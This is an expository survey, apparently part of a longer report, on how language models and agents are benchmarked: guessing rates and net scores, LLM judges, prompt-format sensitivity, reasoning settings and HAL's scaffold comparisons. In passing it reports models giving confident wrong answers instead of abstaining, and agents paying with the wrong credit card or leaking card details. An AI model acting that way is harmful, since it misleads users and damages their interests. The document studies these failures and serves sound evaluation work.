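Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance, so a model that doesn't know the answer may as well guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with current results, gives two further measures:

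guessing rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not fully correct

net score = percentage of questions answered correctly − percentage answered wrongly

The firm calls the first of these the hallucination rate. Its denominator includes partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Guessing raises the expected net score only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

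In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their guessing rates were 81% and 64%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would have answered about 49 wrongly and Grok 4 about 39. Only three of the leading models had a net score above zero.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. The table shows results on the revised set from autumn 2026. The numbers of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the guessing rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are approximate values calculated from the firm's other figures.

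| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 |

When Gemini 4 Carbon came out in late October, it took first place on net score from Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Its accuracy was lower than Claude's, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers.

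Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on both accuracy and net score. It gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but its accuracy is so high that there are few such questions. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling out one right answer. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice. That weighting would be far too harsh for a pub quiz but may be too lenient for questions about drug doses.

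The newest OpenAI models guess often too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would not suspect that it guesses so often.

The guessing rate can also mislead on its own, because a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has one of the lowest rates on the current list, 8%. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with modest knowledge and a low guessing rate may still suit systems with a search tool, since they can recognize when to look something up.

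HELM's calibration error and the guessing rate both concern how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Testers can measure the guessing rate of any model they can query because it requires only the model's answers, whereas the calibration error requires the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

### Grading by language models

Calculating a guessing rate requires labelling each answer as correct, wrong, partial or a refusal. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives each answer and its reference to another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which assigns the label. Checking for an exact match with the reference would be unreliable because models can phrase a correct answer or a refusal in many ways. Human grading would be impractical because the benchmark has 3,000 questions and new models come out often.

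Comparing an answer with a reference is the easiest job for such a judge. For longer work, testers often write a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and have the judge decide whether the work meets each one. GDP.pdf, Surge AI's benchmark about long professional documents, has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 requirements. When quality is hard to define as a list of requirements, the judge can instead compare two pieces of work and pick the better one. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, uses this method to assess presentation and depth of analysis.

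A judge's mistakes are more serious when they favour one model over another, because they can then reverse the order of the models. Mistakes made at the same rate for every model do less harm. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 60.8%, and one with 70% would score 70.1%. The order stays the same and the gap shrinks only slightly.

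The best-known worry of this kind is that a judge prefers work from its own model family. To reduce this, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase. One judge decides each point, without a panel vote, and the firm spreads the decisions evenly among the three, so one judge's preference affects only part of the score. The same judge always handles the same rubric item, which keeps the results for different models comparable. For pairwise comparisons, the statistical model behind the ratings also accounts for each judge's past reliability. GDP.pdf uses a single judge, which isn't told which model wrote the answer, although the style could still reveal it.

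A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. The rubric judges for AA-Briefcase see the finished work but not the files it cites, and they are instructed not to fail an item merely because they can't check a source. A citation could therefore pass even if the cited document doesn't support it. In a legal-work test developed with the company Harvey, the judges compare the work with the source documents, and a serious fabrication reduces the score for the task to zero.

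Strict scoring rules can turn small error rates into large ones. The main score for GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every requirement, about 13 per task. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of requirements at random, about 12% of perfect answers would fail.

Testers can measure a judge's errors directly by having experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must be large enough to compare error rates model by model, because a judge that agrees with the experts 95% of the time overall can still make most of its mistakes in favour of one developer. Where possible, testers can avoid judge errors by using ordinary programs to check the results. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, programs rather than a judge check whether the agent has left the right entries in the simulated apps.

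Changing the judge can change the scores. Surge AI grades its own version of GDP.pdf with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna and also gives the models the documents in a different way. The tasks are identical, but Artificial Analysis warns that the scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

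## Prompts, formats and equal test conditions

Two testers who use the same questions and metric can still get different scores if they adapt the model differently. Adaptation is how a tester gets a general model to attempt a scenario. Liang and colleagues count fine-tuning as adaptation, but they used only prompting, which needs no access to a model's internals. Adaptation by prompting includes the wording of the prompt, the solved examples, the settings for generating text, and a rule for extracting an answer from the output.

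### One question in two formats

HELM's joint format looks like an exam paper. For the anatomy question, the prompt has four parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." |
| Five solved examples | For instance a question about the pleura, with four lettered options and the line "Answer: C" |
| Test question | The question about the body's normal state, with anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis as options A to D |
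| Last line | "Answer:" |

The model then continues the text. HELM sets the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to 0, so the model always produces its most probable next token. HELM also limits the completion to one token. If that token is "D", the software looks up option D and marks the answer as correct. If the token is "The", the software marks the answer as wrong, even if the model would have continued with "The answer is D".

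In the separate format, each answer option has its own prompt. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

One weakness of the separate format is that it favors options with common words. A variant, separate-calibrated, corrects for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question. (The name is unrelated to calibration as a metric.) Here is an example with invented probabilities, in millionths.

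| Option | After the question | On its own | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anabolism | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Catabolism | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Tolerance | 900 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Homeostasis | 800 | 10 | 80 |

The same model would answer the same question with "tolerance" under the plain separate format and "homeostasis" under the calibrated one.

Liang and colleagues used the joint format by default, unless earlier work favoured another format or the options were natural continuations of a text, as in HellaSwag. This format needs one query per question instead of four and lets the model compare the options directly, which matters for options such as "none of the above".

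Treating models equally is hard even in small decisions, such as when to stop an answer. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a limit of 100 tokens allows some models more words than others. For longer answers, HELM therefore normally lets a model write until it produces a marker such as a line break, and sets a token limit only in case the marker never appears.

### How far the format moves a score

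Liang and colleagues tested all three formats on six models. On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters scored 79.1% in the separate format, 54.8% in the calibrated one and 30.2% in the joint one. Guessing would give about 25%, so the same model looked very good in one format and barely better than chance in another. The number of solved examples also differed, with none in the separate prompts and five in the joint prompt. But a solved example usually helped in other tests, so the examples probably don't explain the drop.

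On HellaSwag, the formats ranked in the same order for all six models, so a tester could have used the separate format for every model. No single format suited all six on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Format | OPT (175B) | Anthropic's 52B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% | OPT ahead by 2.8 points |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | OPT ahead by 0.2 points |
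| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% | Anthropic ahead by 38.7 points |
| Each model's best | 58.6% | 69.6% | Anthropic ahead by 11.0 points |

The first three rows are all standardized comparisons, but their results range from no difference between the models to a gap of nearly 40 points.

Prompt wording and examples also affected scores. With one prompt format, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on questions about a source passage, while the score of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. On the same scenario, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different random sets of solved examples. That scenario was unusual, since the median gap between the best and worst set of examples was below 0.03 for 24 of 28 models.

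In 2023 the same problem caused a public dispute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three software implementations of MMLU, which used slightly different prompts and very different ways of determining the model's answer.

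| Implementation | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Berkeley) | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM | The token the model actually writes | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | The most probable full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B in two implementations and lost in the third, the harness, which also raised the scores of the weakest models and lowered those of the strongest. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original implementation, but anyone who compared a harness score with a published one before then would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Implementations still commonly differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the research group Epoch AI compared four popular evaluation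 libraries on the GPQA-Diamond science questions and found that they used different prompts and temperatures.

Developers can also choose a prompting method that suits their own model. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) describe how Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, obtained with a more elaborate prompting method, with GPT-4's score from ordinary prompts with five examples. Under ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

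### How sensitive newer models are

Most of these examples involve old models, and later ones were trained much more to follow instructions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model graded them, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

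This is strong evidence against scoring by probabilities, but it doesn't rule out that the models themselves are somewhat sensitive to the template. On GPQA-Diamond, the same four models had a rank correlation of only 0.50 even with the lenient grader. Human annotators found that Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on just 52% of the questions they checked there. Gemma-2 may have been mostly guessing, since the questions are very hard, but then the template still affected its guesses.

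Language models used as judges also need prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to a judge that ranked four models. Between wordings, 43.3% of rank positions changed on a question-answering task, but none changed on a dialogue task. Using a judge may therefore only move the sensitivity from the tested model's prompt to the judge's prompt.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. Models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the top group stayed clearly apart from the bottom group. The large moves happened in the middle, where a score difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to move a model past several others.

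*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of HELM's own prompts. The study connected HELM to DSPy, a framework that builds and optimizes prompts automatically, and ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The first method was HELM's usual prompt without solved examples. The second was nearly the same prompt in DSPy's layout, and the third also asked the model to reason step by step. The last two used optimizers, which try out solved examples, and in one case new instructions, and keep the combination that scores best on questions set aside for this purpose. HELM did the final scoring for all five methods.

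| Model | HELM's prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

On average, the best method added about six percentage points, and it changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On medical calculations, for example, Claude went from 13 points behind o3-mini to level with it. But some of the changes are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, Claude overtook o3-mini after trailing by 0.8 points, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. The order of the six models by average score is the same in all three columns.

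Nearly all of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimizers reached only 66.3%. o3-mini gained the least and was the only model that already reasoned before answering, so HELM's prompt had lowered the other five models' scores by asking for an immediate answer. Most leading models now reason by default, so this effect has probably shrunk, and the reasoning settings have become more important.

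### Is the same prompt a fair test?

HELM's policy is to give every model the same prompt. The argument for it is that a fair comparison holds the test conditions equal, and using the same prompt makes them equal, so the comparison is fair.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee an equal test, because scores may partly reflect how well each model handles the prompt's format. T0++, one of HELM's 30 models, was designed for prompts without solved examples, but HELM gave it five. On OpenBookQA, OPT and Anthropic's model received the same text in the joint format, but it was evidently harder for one than for the other.

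Evaluators sometimes can't give every model the same text. Mai and Liang had to reformat their prompts for Claude 2 because Anthropic's interface rejected prompts that weren't formatted as a dialogue. Claude 3 accepted the prompt but replied in full sentences, so they added "Answer with only a single letter". These changes almost certainly made the comparison fairer, even though the prompts differed more between models.

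Liang and colleagues defend standard prompts on different grounds. They regard prompting as something users do, and they want models to respond well to plain requests without "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that fails because of an unfamiliar format has a real defect, which the score should reflect. This argument is convincing for a plainly worded question, but less so for five solved examples followed by "Answer:", which few users would type.

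Whether the same prompt is fair therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. The two main alternatives answer different questions.

| Policy | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for every model | How do the models respond to this particular request? | The result may depend on an arbitrary choice of format |
| Best prompt for each model | How well can each model do after somebody has tuned the prompt? | A search for every model, with no guarantee of finding the best prompt |
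| Average over many prompts | How well does each model do for people who word the task in their own way? | More prompts to write and run, and a choice of which wordings to include |

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, turned the two alternatives into metrics. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than a hundred wordings for most of the tasks. Maximum performance is a model's score with its best wording, and average performance is its mean score over all of them. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

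combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task about rhyming words, the open model Falcon-7B tied for first place on maximum performance with 0.74, but its average across prompt wordings was 0.17. The combined score multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and average, which gives Falcon 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A steadier model with a maximum of 0.55 and an average of 0.50 would get 0.52. Falcon would still be the better choice on this task for a company that puts every customer's message into one fixed prompt, because the other wordings will never occur, but it would be a poor choice for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

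Safety testers have a further reason to look for the best prompt. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, points out that once a model is in wide use, many people will try many ways to get better results from it. A low score with one standard prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for a persistent user.

But searching for the best prompt has risks. In tests by Aali and colleagues, one optimizer lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, perhaps because it had only 70 questions to learn from. Picking the highest of several test scores also favours lucky results, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on fresh questions. Developers may also put more effort into prompts for their own model than for its rivals. Aali and colleagues warn that their method could encourage this kind of gaming unless testers standardize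 prompt families or disclose how much they searched.

Searching for good prompts can be inexpensive. Each optimization run cost Aali and colleagues less than $10, although the optimized prompts then added more than 1,700 tokens to every query, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues reduced the number of queries by trying all the wordings on ten questions, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. With 175 wordings and 100 questions, this takes 3,550 queries instead of 17,500. To get a rough estimate of the average across wordings, a tester can draw a random wording for each question, which takes only 100 queries.

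The harder problem with an average is choosing which prompt wordings to include. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write most of theirs, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what users type. If half the wordings are ones no user would choose, the average penalizes models for failures that would hardly ever happen.

A compromise is to give every model the same procedure for finding a prompt. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the framework, proposes asking how models compare with a given program and optimization strategy, instead of simply how they compare on a benchmark. The prompts may then differ, but each model gets the same help. This is a better way to equalize conditions than using identical prompts, though a procedure can also suit one model better than another, as Llama's result shows.

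A single plain prompt with tolerant scoring is a reasonable default for a public leaderboard because anyone can understand and rerun it. When models are a point or two apart, the organizers should try several more prompts before declaring a winner, and report a tie if the order changes.

### Settings for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often at length, before it gives its answer. HELM's joint format would fail with such a model, because the model would use its single permitted token to start reasoning. Testers now have to make several decisions that rarely came up in 2022.

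The most visible test condition is the effort level, a setting for how much the model should reason. Levels have similar names across models but don't form a common scale. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GLM-5.2 offers only "high" and "max", while Kimi K3's reasoning can't be turned off. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of video-game tasks, ran two GPT-6 models at "high", three Chinese models at "max" and another at "xhigh". Readers can't tell whether these conditions are equal, because "high" may mean a few hundred tokens in one model and many thousands in another.

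The effect of reasoning effort also varies by model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models grade proofs and compared their verdicts with reference grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at its default setting, which raised the cost of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61, but its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. Raising the effort from minimal to "xhigh" for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, increased its agreement from 72% to 84%. A test at low effort would therefore have understated GPT-OSS-120B's performance but not Gemini's.

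Models given equal token budgets can still use different numbers of tokens, because a budget is only an upper limit. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at the medium setting used between 7% and 20% of the reasoning tokens available to them. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget eightfold after that added at most 2.1 points for any model family. The number of tokens a model used is thus more informative than its budget.

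An output limit that is too low hurts scores because it cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another experiment, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left more than 99% of 1,319 answers unchanged. Testers can therefore raise the limit until scores stop changing. A generous limit adds little computation, since models that don't need the extra tokens mostly don't use them.

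Testers can't control some settings. HELM could set the temperature to 0 for short answers, but *Failing to Explore* (2026) had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5 models at the default temperature because their interface doesn't let users change it. Many interfaces also no longer reveal token probabilities, which rules out the separate format. In 2024, Mai and Liang gave this as a reason for using the joint format for every model.

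The chat template, which is easier to overlook, is the fixed pattern of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Developers train each chat model on a particular pattern, so using each model's own template is the closest thing to equal treatment, although the resulting texts differ. The template may also control reasoning, and a tester who uses the wrong one may turn reasoning off without noticing. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, switched reasoning on and off through the template for Gemma and Qwen3.5, but through a separate effort setting for GPT-OSS.

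Tool access can matter more than any of these, since a model with a search engine or a code interpreter is doing a different task from one without. Like the choice of scaffold for agents, it can make test conditions unequal. Even one company's results over time may not be comparable. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three tools and attempted 489 of the 500 tasks. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6, and used maximum effort for Opus 4.7. The difference between any two of these scores therefore reflects changes in method as well as progress in the models.

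One solution is to list each combination of model and setting separately instead of looking for a single fair setting. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, has 37 entries, each a model at a particular effort level. Readers can compare the settings they would use, but the leaderboard is longer and more expensive to produce, and it no longer gives one score per model.

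## Agent systems as the thing evaluated

HELM's scheme of scenario, adaptation and metric doesn't fit well when a model works in steps and uses tools. In TAU-bench Airline, for example, a customer might ask to move a flight. The agent has to ask for the reservation number, look up the booking, check the airline's rules, change the flight and charge a card. HELM lists "homeostasis" in advance as the one correct text, but this conversation can go many ways, so the tester has to check whether the agent changed the right booking and charged the right amount.

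When an agent handles airline requests, its actions change the airline's database, so every attempt needs a fresh copy. Attempts vary in length and therefore in price, since one agent may need five model calls for a request and another fifty. A failed attempt can also do damage, as when some agents in HAL's tests paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details.

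### What replaces HELM's parts

Most parts of HELM have a counterpart in agent evaluation, though the counterpart is usually larger.

| HELM | Agent evaluation | Example: repairing software |
|---|---|---|
| Instance: an input with reference answers | Task: an instruction, an environment and a grader | A bug report, a copy of the program's code, and tests that the repaired program must pass |
| Adaptation: prompt, solved examples, output settings | Scaffold: prompts, tools, control code, limits on steps | A command line for reading, editing and running the code |
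| Metrics on the completion | Metrics on the outcome | Share of bugs repaired |
| No counterpart | Metrics on the trace | Whether the agent tested its repair or deleted unrelated files |
| Calibration from answer probabilities | No direct counterpart | None, because nobody can list all possible repairs and compare their probabilities |

HELM doesn't need trace metrics because a completion has no effect on anything outside the test. For an agent, the trace may be the only evidence of how it reached its result and what else it did along the way. HELM's calibration error doesn't apply directly to agents, because it uses the probabilities the model assigns, and asking an agent how confident it is measures only what the agent reports.

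HAL's main leaderboard reports accuracy, dollar cost and tokens but, unlike HELM, has no columns for fairness, bias or toxicity. It adds the scaffold as a separate dimension, so readers can look up the same model in different scaffolds.

### How HAL runs an agent

HAL's harness requires very little of a scaffold. The developer has to provide one Python function, `run(input)`, which receives tasks and returns an answer for each. An evaluation then goes as follows:

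1. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need, the time limits and the scoring procedure.
2. The harness sets up a separate environment for each task and copies the files into it.
3. The harness calls `run`, and the scaffold works on the task with whatever prompts, tools and model calls its developer has programmed.
4. Weave, a logging library, records every model call with its settings and token counts, and labels it with the task it belongs to.
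5. When the function returns or time runs out, the harness collects the answer and the logs and deletes the environment.
6. The benchmark's own code scores the answers, and the harness calculates the cost from the token counts and the current price list.

This arrangement separates scaffolds from benchmarks. Connecting ten scaffolds to nine benchmarks through a common interface takes about 19 pieces of custom software, one for each scaffold and each benchmark, instead of as many as 90. HAL's general-purpose scaffold still gets a few extra instructions for each benchmark, such as the answer format. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a benchmark used to take one person up to a week and now takes hours. Another library, LiteLLM, translates model calls between providers, so developers can switch models without rewriting the scaffold.

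The environment can be the developer's own computer, a Docker container or a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running locally is convenient for development but offers no isolation. Containers isolate each task with little overhead. The cloud option can run hundreds of machines at once, some with graphics processors, and reduces an evaluation from weeks to hours. Running so many tasks in parallel makes the timings unreliable, because agents may be waiting for an overloaded model provider. HAL's cost figures for SWE-Agent, one of the scaffolds, are also too high, because they ignore the discount for reusing text that the provider has already processed.

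The separation also fails when a benchmark's tasks contain instructions that belong in the scaffold. The tasks in AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, include an instruction to return an empty answer if the agent can't find the information. The scaffold HAL used included a conflicting instruction to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models tried to follow both and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

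HAL is one of several such frameworks. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers standard tasks, secure sandboxes and a trace viewer. Kapoor and colleagues judged that HAL had more support for comparing costs and running tasks in parallel, but they are the HAL team and their comparison dates from 2025. Harbor, a newer framework, can run finished coding products. Liu and Han (2026) used it in *What Does a Harness Buy?* to start one container per attempt and grade the result with the benchmark's own tests. Vats and Golev (2026) used it in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* to give three coding agents identical tasks, but found that it offered no way to limit the number of turns for one of them. Both papers use "harness" for what the HAL team calls a scaffold.

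### The design of HAL's study

For the published study, the HAL team surveyed 30 agent benchmarks in five domains and chose one to three from each, looking for tasks that really test the ability in question. They excluded cybersecurity because its benchmarks were too difficult to connect to HAL, leaving nine benchmarks in four domains.

| Domain | Benchmark and number of tasks | Scaffolds in the main analysis |
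|---|---|---|
| Web | Online Mind2Web (300) | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| Web | AssistantBench (33) | Browser-Use |
| Web | GAIA (165) | Open Deep Research |
| Science | CORE-Bench Hard (45) | CORE-Agent, generalist |
| Science | ScienceAgentBench (102) | Self-Debug |
| Science | SciCode (65) | Tool Calling |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified Mini (50) | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| Programming | USACO (307) | Episodic + Semantic |
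| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline (50) | Generalist |

The HAL team built the generalist scaffold to work on many benchmarks. It has a search engine, a web browser, a command line, a file editor and a few other tools, and may take up to 200 steps per task. The other scaffolds come from earlier work, and most were made for a particular benchmark or type of task.

The team tested nine models, from the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1, and ran three of them at two reasoning levels. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The team couldn't afford to test every combination. For instance, it used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the Opus tests to cost about $20,000.

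Of HAL's three dimensions, scaffolds have the least coverage. Only three benchmarks have two scaffolds in the main analysis. TAU-bench would have been a fourth, but its official scaffold contained some of the test questions. HAL's results can therefore show that scaffolds matter, but they provide little evidence about how scaffolds in general affect a given model.

### Scaffold effects in HAL

On CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code behind a scientific paper and must install it, run it and answer questions about the results. CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark, beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons where both used the same model and reasoning level. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12. Some of the wins on CORE-Bench are too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 24.4% with CORE-Agent and 22.2% with the generalist,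 a difference of one task out of 45. The differences on SWE-bench were often much larger, but they varied greatly between models.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% |

o3 repaired 23 of 50 bugs in one scaffold and none in the other. It was clearly able to repair bugs, so the zero probably reflects a poor fit between o3 and the generalist scaffold. Someone who had seen only the generalist results would have concluded that Claude models were far ahead of OpenAI's at this work.

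Kapoor and colleagues conclude that general scaffolds sacrifice accuracy, but in their additional results on GAIA, six of the nine models and settings they ran in both scaffolds did better with the generalist than with Open Deep Research. They left these results out of the main analysis because they hadn't run the generalist with every model. A scaffold made for a type of task is often better, but not reliably so.

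On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, whether SeeAct or Browser-Use was the better scaffold depended on the model. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software.

| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% |
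| o3 | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 18.3% | 31.7% |

Kapoor and colleagues summarize this as Claude models doing better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models doing better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, but it is also the only OpenAI model in the table that doesn't reason before answering, so whether a model reasons may matter more here than who developed it. Either way, the scaffold changes the ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 6 points with Browser-Use and trails it by 14 with SeeAct.

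### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the best CORE-Agent result on CORE-Bench Hard, 51.1%. The HAL team then ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Princeton University's project page, *HAL*, reports that this agent scored 77.8%, which rose to 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

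The newer model can't account for the whole jump, because the team found that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The page doesn't list the model's CORE-Agent score, but no CORE-Agent result is above 51.1%, so changing the scaffold apparently raised Opus 4.5's score by at least 27 points. Regrading added another 18 points, or about eight of the 45 tasks.

Claude Code, a general coding tool, clearly beat CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark. CORE-Agent's earlier lead over the generalist may therefore have had more to do with the quality of those two scaffolds than with specialization. A fixed scaffold can also become outdated. If the team had kept testing every new model in CORE-Agent for comparability, the leaderboard would have continued to understate what the models could do.

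### Coding agents in 2026

More recent studies of coding agents find much smaller differences in accuracy. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, for a total of 300 attempts.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
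| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For either model, the scaffolds' pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap comes close to statistical significance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, with a similar pattern for both models. Goose often stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode ran out of time more often than it submitted a wrong solution. A pass rate doesn't reveal these differences, which matter to anyone who has to check the results.

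The factor of 40 may partly reflect a difference in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev name as one likely cause of the gap. They had to rely on the total that Goose reports, while their totals for the other two scaffolds include text the provider had already processed and stored. Goose's total for Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is suspiciously low for a scaffold that presumably has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn.

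Liu and Han's figures are probably a better guide to what users would pay, because they price stored, new and output tokens separately at each developer's rates. On some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but on another it cost three to four times as much.

In a better test of accuracy, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. On 447 easier tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

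Some real effects did appear, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because some of the model's responses hit the output limit and OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

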